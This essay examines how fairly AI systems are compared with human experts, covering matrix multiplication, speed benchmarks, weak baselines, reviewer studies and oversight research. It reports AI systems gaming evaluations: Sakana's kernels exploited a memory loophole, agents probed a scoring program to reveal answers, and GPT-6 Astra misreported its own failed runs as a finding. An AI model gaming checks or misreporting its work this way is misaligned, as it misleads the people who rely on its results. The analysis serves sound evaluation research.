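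This kind of mistake is easy to make. Quanta Magazine also describes a team led by Google DeepMind that used AI to go through 700 problems marked as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so people had already solved about 70 percent of the 13 problems it could close.

An overlooked solution to the unit distance problem would be much more surprising, because so many specialists followed the problem. But prior art can also consist of ideas. Wood notes that the model's paper failed to cite closely related work. A mathematician who leaves out such work usually didn't know about it, but a language model may have trained on it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the tools as familiar and their use on this problem as apparently new. That is a narrower kind of novelty, though much of human mathematics is new in the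 same way.

### 48 multiplications instead of 49

The most disputed case of prior art concerns matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it twice reduces the 4-by-4 case to 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

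AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program while an automatic test keeps the best versions. Its white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reported a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, and called it the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. Algebra is enough to check that the method works, but it is harder to establish that the method was new.

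Critics pointed to older methods that seem to do as well or better. Shmuel Winograd published one in 1968, based on this identity:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The left side has two multiplications and the right side has three. But a₁a₂ involves only the first matrix and b₁b₂ only the second, so a program can calculate each once and reuse it for a whole row or column of the answer. For 4-by-4 matrices, the 16 entries need two multiplications each, and the four rows and four columns also need two each, for a total of 32 + 8 + 8 = 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

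Winograd's identity works only if the entries commute, meaning the order of multiplication makes no difference. Multiplying out the brackets gives b₂a₂, but the answer should contain a₂b₂. These are equal for ordinary and complex numbers but usually not for matrices.

Saving one multiplication on a 4-by-4 matrix is worth almost nothing unless the method is applied recursively. A program can cut a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix into 16 blocks and treat each block as a single entry. AlphaEvolve's method then needs 48 block multiplications, and the program can do each of them the same way, through six levels in all. The total is 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, about 12 percent fewer. Winograd's and Waksman's methods would give wrong answers at the first level because they assume that entries commute, and blocks are matrices, which don't.

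The critics are therefore right about the wording of the white paper's abstract. Complex numbers commute, so 46 multiplications have been known since 1970 to be enough for the task it describes. But it would be wrong to conclude that AlphaEvolve's method was old, because it also works when the matrix entries don't commute.

Igor Kaporin announced a similar result in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve's, which is a bigger problem for the claim to be first. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) mention his announcement in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. According to a later analysis they cite, the two methods are different, and Kaporin's cannot be rewritten without complex numbers. Dumas and colleagues rewrote AlphaEvolve's without them, which makes it more useful for ordinary matrices.

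The number of multiplications is also a proxy metric, because computers have to do additions too. The best version that Dumas and colleagues give takes about 7n^2.792 operations in total for n-by-n matrices, while a 2017 refinement of Strassen's method takes about 5n^2.807. The new method has the smaller exponent but the larger multiplier, so on these figures it would need fewer operations only for matrices with more than about six billion rows. Further work may reduce the multiplier, but for now the result is a mathematical advance that probably won't speed up software.

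### Methods for learning games, simplified by people

Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to design methods for learning games with hidden information, such as poker. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), AlphaEvolve started from a human-written method called CFR+. A program using CFR+ or a related method plays a game against itself repeatedly. After each round, it calculates the "regret" for every action, meaning how much better that action would have done than the actions the program took. It then chooses high-regret actions more often.

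Li and colleagues scored each method by its exploitability, the average amount that players could gain by switching to the best possible reply. The best possible score is zero. Exploitability measures the worst case, which was hard to find for the Go program KataGo, but in small games a computer can calculate it exactly by checking every possible line of play.

AlphaEvolve improved its method on four games, and the researchers then tested the method on those and 14 others. After 1,000 rounds of learning, the method had lower exploitability than all seven human-designed methods on 15 of the 18 games and ranked in the top three on the rest. One of the seven dates from 2026, so the algorithmic baseline was up to date. Overall, Li and colleagues describe the AI-designed methods as competitive with the best human-designed ones.

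The researchers then removed parts of AlphaEvolve's method one at a time to test their effects. Several parts helped on the training games but hardly at all on the others. A simplified version kept three main ideas, including leaving out the first 500 rounds when averaging the program's play. Its exploitability was typically about six times higher than the original's on the training games but 24 percent lower on the other games. AlphaEvolve had partly fitted its design to the training games, and people made it more general by removing parts. The simplified version is therefore joint work, which is hard to credit to either side in a comparison of humans and AI.

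The 500-round rule may also suit a test that stops at 1,000 rounds. Comparing the methods at several stopping points would show whether the rule helps more generally.

Li and colleagues caution that these methods come from a single AlphaEvolve run. The exploitability scores are exact, so luck can't explain them. But another run might have found worse methods or nothing useful, so one run can't show how reliably AlphaEvolve designs good methods. They also have no proof that the methods always converge on a solution, and they tested only games small enough for exact calculation.

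### When a speed test goes wrong

Speed seems as easy to check as algebra, by running two programs and timing them. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels, the small programs that do calculations on a graphics processor. Sakana said its kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

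Within about a day, outside programmers found that some of the kernels didn't work. One of Sakana's examples, with a reported 150-fold speed-up, ran three times slower than PyTorch when a user tested it properly. The evaluation was supposed to run the PyTorch code, run the new kernel and compare the two answers. But PyTorch's correct answer could still be in the processor's memory when the kernel started, so a kernel that did little or no work could pass the check by returning that leftover answer, and finish very quickly.

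Sakana apologised and acknowledged that its system had exploited this memory fault and other loopholes in the test tasks. It said it would tighten the evaluation and revise its paper. The researchers later published a stricter benchmark.

A rough calculation would have shown that the 150-times speedup was suspect. The example multiplied two matrices in which every entry above the diagonal is zero, and skipping those zeros cuts the work to about a sixth. PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication already runs close to the processor's top speed on large matrices, so a correct kernel doing the same arithmetic could hardly have been much more than six times faster.

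Even a correct kernel would have faced a weak baseline. PyTorch's individual operations are well optimised, but the test tasks called them one after another, and nobody had tuned the combination. One task multiplied a full 4,096-by-4,096 matrix by one that was zero except on its diagonal. The PyTorch code multiplied all the zeros too, which takes 4,096 times as many multiplications as necessary. A competent programmer would avoid this with one line of code. Sakana also compared its kernels with PyTorch's automatic optimiser, which is a better baseline. But a claim to beat experts would need a comparison with kernels that specialists had written for the same tasks and processor.

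### Which designs have a check or a bound?

A direct check can show that a design works, but not how much it could be improved. Showing that requires a provable bound, a limit that no design can pass. Some problems have both a direct check and a bound, as in a recent study of trading rules. Under one such rule, a buyer and a seller flip a coin, and the winner names a take-it-or-leave-it price. Economists want to know how far this rule can fall short of the best possible gains from trade. They once thought the best possible gains were never more than twice what the rule achieves, but in 2021 researchers found an example where the ratio was about 2.02.

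Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, used AlphaEvolve to find an example with a ratio of 2.0749. An earlier proof shows that the ratio can never exceed 3.15, so the true worst case is somewhere between the two. They calculated the new ratio in whole numbers, which rules out rounding errors, so the new example is certainly worse for the coin-flip rule than the old one, which had a ratio of 2.02. But far fewer people had probably tried to beat 2.02 than had worked on Erdős's problem, so the result is weak evidence that AI searches better than economists do.

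Other problems have a reliable check or a known limit on performance, but not both. Anyone can check a method for multiplying matrices, but nobody knows the fewest multiplications needed for 4-by-4 matrices. For a single-item auction, Myerson's optimum is an upper bound on revenue, but a neural network's revenue can be compared with it only if the auction is truthful, which can be hard to verify. Software has a known limit and a partial check. A processor's top speed limits how fast a kernel can run, but passing a set of tests doesn't prove that the kernel always gives the right answer.

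Chip layouts, drugs and tax rules have no useful bound. Direct checks cover only part of what matters, such as how late a chip's signals arrive or whether a molecule resembles a known drug. For these designs, a claim that AI does better than experts still depends on comparing it with good experts who had a fair chance.

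## What makes a comparison with human experts fair?

Many published comparisons are unfair to the human side. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim describe their search for every paper that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow and compared its speed with that of a standard, human-written method. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 reported that machine learning outperformed the standard method. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76, or 79 percent, used a weak baseline.

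They applied two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. As an invented example, suppose a standard program takes 100 seconds to find an answer accurate to 0.01 percent, or one second to find one accurate to 1 percent. A neural network that reaches 1 percent accuracy in two seconds is 50 times faster than the program's slow setting, but takes twice as long as the program does at the same accuracy. The second rule is to compare against an efficient standard method for the equation in question. Choosing one takes expertise, and a poor choice can be orders of magnitude slower than the best method.

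McGreivy and Hakim then reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. In one case, a method that was supposedly 12 times faster turned out to be 35 to 500 times slower. The most cited of the 76 papers had reported a speed-up of up to 1,000 times, and its method was still faster in the rerun, but only by a factor of seven. A weak baseline therefore usually exaggerates a method's lead, but it doesn't prove that the claim is false. The ten comparisons came mostly from highly cited papers on fairly simple problems, so the standard methods might win less often in the rest.

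Researchers also tend not to mention comparisons they lose. McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 papers on a different machine-learning method, which is known to be slower than standard methods at these problems. Only 8 percent of them mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80 percent of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard methods.

The problem also occurs outside fluid flow. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that had each presented a deep-learning method. For each task, they had an AI model, Claude Opus 5, write a reasonable baseline five separate times, with no pre-trained networks and at most 30 minutes of running time. The median baseline matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 36 tasks.

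They measured how close each baseline came with this formula:

baseline strength = (baseline − trivial) / (published method − trivial)

Here "trivial" is the score from a rule such as always guessing the most common answer. If that rule scores 60 percent, the published method 90 percent and the new baseline 87 percent, the baseline's strength is 27/30, or 90 percent. Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5 percent.

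The 12 ties and wins have some caveats. Ellington and colleagues used the scores in the papers instead of rerunning the published methods, and the instructions Claude could read often stated the score it had to beat. Some of the "simple" baselines were themselves neural networks. A method that only ties with a simple one can still be useful if it helps scientists understand why a prediction is right. But authors and reviewers now have an easy way to check whether a baseline is weak, at least for prediction tasks with public data.

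### What a paper should report about its experts

Strengthening a human baseline is harder because nobody can exactly repeat what the people did, so readers depend on what the researchers recorded. Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and found both the methods and the documentation lacking. They also drew on research on measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines.

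*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard that builds partly on that review. It covers tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but its rules for human baselines would suit most fields. It cites Wei and colleagues on several common faults: too few participants, tests that researchers shortened for the human participants to save money, and claims of beating the "human average" that don't specify which humans.

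| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them |
| Results | Suitable summary figures, such as an average | Margins of error, reasons for choosing those figures, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed, and resources such as internet access | Incentives, and the time people actually spent |
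| No human baseline | The reason, and another way to interpret the score | Details supporting the reason, and the main uncertainties in the alternative |

Google's 2021 chip paper would fall short on the first row if Markov is right that it doesn't describe the engineers' qualifications. The study of 21 physicians would meet most of the minimum requirements, because Nori and colleagues reported who the physicians were, what they weren't allowed to use and how long they took. STREAM grades only how well a report describes a test, so a careful description of a weak baseline can still get full marks.

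*BetterBench* (2024), a scoring system for AI benchmarks, similarly gives a benchmark 10 out of 15 points for stating how well humans do, and the last five only if it also explains how their performance was measured. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM and found noticeable gaps, especially in example questions and testing conditions.

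McCaslin and colleagues point out that in tests for dangerous abilities, a weak human baseline makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A company may then add unnecessary safeguards. When a company is deciding whether to replace its experts, a weak baseline leads it to remove people it needs.

### The average expert or the best of five?

Even when a study describes its experts well, an AI system can outperform most of them and still lose to the best one. Suppose experts' skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the system is one standard deviation above their average. It is then better than about 84 percent of experts, but the more experts a study includes, the less likely the system is to beat the best of them.

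| Experts in the study | Expected skill of the best one (standard deviations above average) | Chance that the AI system is better than all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 42% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 18% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3% |

The system's skill is the same in every row. With five experts, researchers could truthfully report that it comfortably beat the average expert, but it would probably have lost to the best one. Recruiting more experts makes the average more precise without tending to raise or lower it, but it raises the expected performance of the best expert. A paper should therefore give both figures and the number of experts. Sometimes the system wins on either measure, as when Nori and colleagues' AI system was far more accurate than even the best of their physicians.

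Using the best score also creates a problem, because the top scorer was probably lucky as well as good. If luck and skill cause equal amounts of variation, the best of five scores will be, on average, about 1.64 standard deviations of skill above the mean. The person who got it would average only about 0.82 above the mean on a second try. An AI system that had to beat the first score would therefore have to beat a result that the expert would probably not repeat. Researchers can avoid this by retesting the top scorer and using only the second score.

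Skill may not follow a bell curve either. In chess or research mathematics, a few people are far better than nearly all other professionals, and a sample of five will almost certainly miss them. Researchers who claim that an AI beats the world's best have to test it against those few people, as Sokota and colleagues did when they recruited a four-time Stratego world champion.

### Ten wins in ten games

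A perfect record can also be weaker evidence than it looks. If a program's true win rate is p, and the games are independent, it wins ten in a row with probability p¹⁰. The usual 95 percent lower limit is the value of p that would make such a streak happen only one time in 20:

p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/10) = 0.74

After ten wins in ten games, the true win rate could plausibly be as low as 74 percent. To show that a program wins at least 90 percent of its games, researchers would need 29 straight wins. They would need 59 for 95 percent and 299 for 99 percent.

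This calculation applies only to more games against the same opponents. AlphaStar's ten wins in December 2018 came against two professionals, so they count as two successes out of two when estimating the share of professionals it could beat. The lower limit on that share is 0.05^(1/2), or 22 percent, and another hundred games against the same two men wouldn't have raised it. Similarly, 1,000 layouts of one chip block reveal little about design skill on other blocks.

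A study with only five experts could also easily miss a large gap between their performance and an AI system's. If the scores are similar, the researchers may report "no significant difference", which readers may take to mean that the two are equally good. Showing that AI is no worse than experts requires a different calculation, called a non-inferiority test.

### The best of many attempts

An AI system can try the same problem again and again, while most studies get one attempt from each person. If the system solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

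1 − (1 − p)^k

A system that succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 52 percent chance of at least one success in seven attempts, slightly better than the chance of an expert who succeeds 50 percent of the time and tries once. With 20 attempts, the system's chance rises to 88 percent.

The same applies to designs that get a score instead of a pass or fail. Suppose the system's designs are typically one standard deviation worse than the expert's, with the same spread. A single AI design beats a single expert design 24 percent of the time, but the best of ten AI designs beats a single expert design 68 percent of the time, even though the system is no better at designing.

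Counting only the best of ten designs is fair only if someone can pick out the best one without already knowing the answer. A mathematician who wants a counterexample can check each of 1,000 proposals in seconds and throw away 999, so the relevant figure is how often at least one attempt succeeds. A drug company can't give ten molecules to patients and keep the one that works, so the relevant figure is the quality of the molecule the system would choose before the trial.

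Choosing the best attempt is difficult in practice. On nine tasks, Ellington and colleagues found that a single attempt by Claude reached an average strength of 0.88. Claude's scripts also estimated their own accuracy on data not used for training, and using those estimates to choose one of five attempts raised the average only to 0.90. The attempts tended to be similar, and the estimates were only a rough guide to the real scores. The formula above assumes that attempts are independent and that the best one is always chosen, so it gives the most that extra attempts could add.

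The fairest remedy is to give both sides the same number of attempts or the same budget. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, the average price of one human attempt would have bought about 32 attempts by Opus 5.5. A company that can recognise a good result should compare the best of those 32 with the expert's single attempt, while one that can't should compare a single attempt from each.

### Two hours or thirty-two?

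The time limit can determine whether experts or AI score higher, as it did in *PaperBench*. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published RE-Bench, in which human experts and AI agents worked on the same AI research problems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

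The agents in RE-Bench are long out of date, and people no longer reliably beat AI when given plenty of time. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) allowed up to 120 hours per task, and Opus 5.5 still used its computing time more efficiently than the experts. However, their tasks had a clear score to improve, which much research lacks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "no", based on early evidence from a newer test, InnovationEval.

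More time doesn't always help an AI system, either. When Ellington and colleagues raised the limit on running time from 30 minutes to 150, the average strength of Claude's baselines stayed at 0.88. It reached 0.96 when Claude could spend five hours revising and retrying. With only nine tasks, that gain could be due to chance. Claude could also read the published scores during the five-hour runs, but not during the single attempts.

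This suggests testing at several time limits and publishing the results for each. If a study can test only one limit, it should match the time people have in the real job. For example, two hours is reasonable for an emergency repair but much too short for a research project.

Budgets are sometimes better matched in money than in hours, because the cost of an hour of computing varies widely. On one design, for instance, AlphaChip used 24 times as much computing as simulated annealing. A budget in money can cover both people and machines, but it has to include every cost. OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 test of professional work, led to widespread claims that AI did the tasks about 100 times faster and cheaper than people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* objects that those figures include only the cost of running the model. Somebody still has to explain the task, check the result and fit it into the rest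 of the work.

### Standards taken from real jobs

GDPval's comparison of quality was better than its comparison of cost. OpenAI worked with professionals who had an average of 14 years' experience to collect 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Other professionals then compared the human and AI work without knowing which was which. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the best model of 2025 did at least as well as the human expert in just under half of the tasks. The baseline was work that experts had actually produced, although the graders often disagreed with each other.

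*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) uses a different kind of baseline. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave AI models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results on the criteria it would apply to an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 percent.

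That doesn't mean AI could do 65 percent of the job, because Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then wrongly reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

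Epoch repeated the test on newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65 percent, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, which would have counted as a success if Epoch had set its standard by what it accepts from contractors.

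The test has the great advantage of measuring whether the work is good enough to use, which is what an employer wants to know. But it compares AI with what Epoch expects of its employees rather than with what they produce, and employees presumably have drafts sent back too. To measure the gap between expectations and performance, Epoch could have staff do the same tasks and mix their first drafts in with the models' before grading.

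Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that AI has mastered is sensible in a test meant to find out what AI still can't do, but it means the average score will tend to understate how much of Epoch's work AI can handle.

### When experts are too expensive or beside the point

Good human baselines are expensive. McCaslin and colleagues give a made-up example of a well-reported one, in which 15 experts are each paid $200 an hour for up to eight hours. That comes to as much as $24,000 before bonuses for a single test. Companies release new models every few months, and requiring a fresh expert baseline for every test would mean fewer tests.

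Experts don't have to repeat the test for every model, though. Researchers can measure 15 experts properly once and compare many models with those results, as long as the questions and the tools that experts normally use haven't changed much. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) suggests also saving money by screening every model with cheap automatic tests and keeping the expensive studies with real participants for systems that are close to being used.

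Kulveit and colleagues also object, more basically, that a contest between a person and an AI system often measures the wrong thing. Most people who use AI at work use it as a helper, so an employer needs to know how well the two perform together. Testing AI systems alone would favor the most accurate one, which isn't always the best helper. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which raising an AI system's accuracy made the human–AI team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong.

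They don't want to abandon tests of AI alone, and give driverless cars as a case where such tests are essential. Driverless cars also show when the average person is the right baseline. Suppose a car causes half as many crashes as the average driver on the same roads and in the same weather. Replacing a typical cross-section of drivers with it would prevent crashes, even if the most careful tenth of drivers might be safer still.

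The fair baseline is whatever would happen without the AI. If the AI would replace people, it should be compared with the average of those people. For a city that wants to replace its bus drivers, who are trained and sober, the average motorist is a weak baseline. A village clinic with no doctor might reasonably compare a diagnostic program with a nurse and a textbook, while a teaching hospital should compare it with its specialists.

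### Baselines that are unfair to AI

Researchers can also set the human baseline too high. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of small games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. Its designers tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco. For each level of a game, the baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best person. The AI system's score on a level it completes is

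level score = (baseline actions / AI system's actions)²

The score can't go above 100 percent, and a system that needs more than five times the baseline number of actions gets zero. If the second-best person finished a level in ten actions, the scores are as follows.

| AI system's actions | Score |
|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 13 | 59% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 51 or more | 0% |

A score of 25 percent here means that the system took twice as many actions as someone who was nearly the best in the group. Many of the other participants may have done no better than the system, but a reader might take the score to mean that it is a quarter as good as an ordinary person.

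The cap makes matters worse, because a system loses points on its bad levels and gains none on its good ones. If the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a system takes 8 on half of the levels and 12 on the other half, it uses as many actions in total as the baseline but scores only 85 percent. The second-best person can also be different on each level. To score 100 percent overall, a system has to equal or beat the second-best person on every level, which perhaps none of the participants could do.

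Luck also makes a fair comparison harder. Some levels hide part of the map, so a player may find the short route by chance, and the second-best result out of many probably involved some luck. Critics have also complained that the AI systems weren't told that fewer actions would earn a higher score.

Counting actions still makes sense, because the benchmark is supposed to measure how quickly a player learns, and a program that tries every possible move will eventually finish many levels without understanding the game. When the critics raised these points, AI scores were so low that a more lenient rule wouldn't have changed the conclusion. The choice of rule would matter much more for a system close to human level, because counting actions could make that system look well below human level.

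The designers could fix most of this without testing more people, by scoring the human participants with the same formula and publishing the median. This could change the baseline considerably. For ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, human performance would be close to 100 percent if it counted every task that at least some people solved, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives the success rate over all 13,405 recorded human attempts as 62 percent.

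## What comparison should be required before AI takes over oversight work?

Companies considering AI for oversight may come across three claims:

- AI checks work better than people do.
- AI designs better methods of oversight than researchers do.
- AI has reached an ability that calls for new safeguards.

A weak baseline makes all of these look true too soon, but the mistake isn't equally harmful in every case.

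### AI reviewers against human reviewers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, published in May 2026, is one of the largest comparisons of AI and expert checkers. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

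OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent on a measure that combines all three judgments, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2 percent. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would appear less than one time in a hundred. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated human. The baseline was experts doing their normal job. AI companies have released much stronger models since.

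But the score measures how good a reviewer's criticisms are and doesn't count the faults the reviewer missed. The AI models were told to make at most five criticisms per paper and averaged 4.2, while human reviewers had no such limit and averaged 8.8. A reviewer with four excellent points and four trivial ones would score 50 percent by listing all eight and 100 percent by listing only the best four, despite having noticed the same faults. The journals also published all 82 papers, so few of them can have had fatal flaws to catch.

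In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether AI models reject bad work. They extracted 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, leaving out the results, and asked 12 models whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. For 327 of the proposals, the correct answer was the judgement of a machine-learning researcher who saw only the plan. The models recognised about 35 percent of the unsound proposals in this group. On the full set, where the correct answers came from the conference reviewers' scores, they recognised 26 percent.

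Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong. The table shows the average results for the full set.

| Instructions | Unsound proposals rejected | Sound proposals accepted | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
| Strict | 80.1% | 36.2% | 58.2% |

A coin toss would average 50 percent. The strict instructions changed which mistakes the models made but didn't make them better judges overall. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, so it caught all the unsound ones but was useless as a checker because it also rejected all the sound ones. Any test of a checker therefore has to count false alarms too.

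These results are poor, but they don't show that people would do better. The 12 researchers in the study supplied the answers and didn't compete against the models. The conference reviewers had an easier job, since they saw the finished papers with their results.

In 2024, OpenAI reported that CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in computer code, caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. The result doesn't show how CriticGPT would have compared with the senior engineers who approve changes to important software.

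### AI that designs methods of oversight

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model has to teach a stronger one. They measure success with this formula:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student reaches 75 percent, the method has recovered half the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling.

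In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For the human baseline, two of the paper's authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The paper concludes that the agents "outperform human researchers".

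Two people are a very small baseline, and these two adjusted old methods while the agents could invent new ones. Wen and colleagues don't say how much computing power the two people used, so readers can't tell whether the agents used the same amount.

The agents could also send answers to the scoring program as often as they liked. On yes-or-no questions, some agents changed one answer, resubmitted everything and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others found patterns in the data that let them skip the weak teacher. The authors had not predicted these tricks, and they recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new data.

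Wen and colleagues got mixed results when they tested the agents' methods on new data. The best method also worked on mathematics and computer code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. The researchers then tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the system that Anthropic uses to train its products. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, which is possible, but nobody has yet shown that it helps at that scale.

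*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a follow-up study, used a much larger human baseline. AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten common faults in AI models, such as deceiving or flattering users. The baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

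The AI methods passed stronger checks this time. For all ten faults, the leading method also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on larger models.

The comparison with people is weaker. The researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 methods that the agents tried and improved. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero after the study excluded methods that damaged the model's other abilities. Researchers who learned of this side effect might have fixed it quickly. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas.

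The agents' main unfair advantage was feedback rather than money. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours at about $4 an hour each, or at most $960, while one researcher's eight hours cost up to $1,200. Each method took about half an hour to train on one processor, so 150 methods needed about 75 hours of computing. A fairer test would give a few researchers the same 75 hours of computing time and several weeks to use it.

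Both studies also chose problems with a score that the agents could raise. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to judge. Much oversight work is hard to judge, because checkers have to notice faults that nobody has thought to measure.

### When a weak baseline is the cautious choice

AI companies also use comparisons to decide when they need new safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for the speed of AI research. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company can meet it if its models improve at twice the baseline pace and AI plausibly accounts for much of the speed-up. The comparison is a simple ratio:

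acceleration = current yearly progress / yearly progress without AI's help

Suppose a company's models now gain 20 points a year on some test. If the company compares this with a slow period, when they gained 9 points a year, the acceleration is 2.2, which meets the threshold. If it chooses a period when they gained 12 points a year, the acceleration is only 1.7.

The weaker baseline triggers the safeguards earlier. If that turns out to be too early, it is usually a smaller mistake than taking precautions too late. Zinner notes that Anthropic's policy uses two baselines: the progress the company would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Using the fastest period would be good practice in a claim that AI beats experts, but here it makes the threshold harder to reach.

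METR spent 11 weeks examining how fast research was moving at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure as 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, and METR acknowledges that progress may have been unusually slow then, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

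The interval runs from below 2 to 2.8, so the measurement doesn't show whether the pace has doubled. A company's response should depend on which mistake is worse. It should act on safeguards if the high end of the interval reaches the threshold, as it does here, but it should replace people only if AI would still be good enough at the low end.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Relying on a forecast is sensible here, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished.

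Anthropic's earlier statements were less cautious. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold. A measurement this rough cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2.

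A deliberately weak baseline still isn't a good way to be cautious. False alarms cost money, and staff may ignore a threshold that is constantly crossed. Somebody could also cite an exaggerated acceleration figure as proof that AI is ready to take over safety research, where the same error is dangerous. A company should therefore estimate the acceleration as accurately as it can and build caution into its decision rule. Outsiders also need to see the evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

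### A standard for replacing human checkers

Before a company removes people from a checking job, it should meet three requirements:

- It compares the AI with the whole process that the AI would replace, including people who use AI tools.
- It measures worst cases and shared blind spots as well as averages.
- It decides beforehand how much worse than that process the AI may be, then shows that the AI isn't worse by more than that amount.

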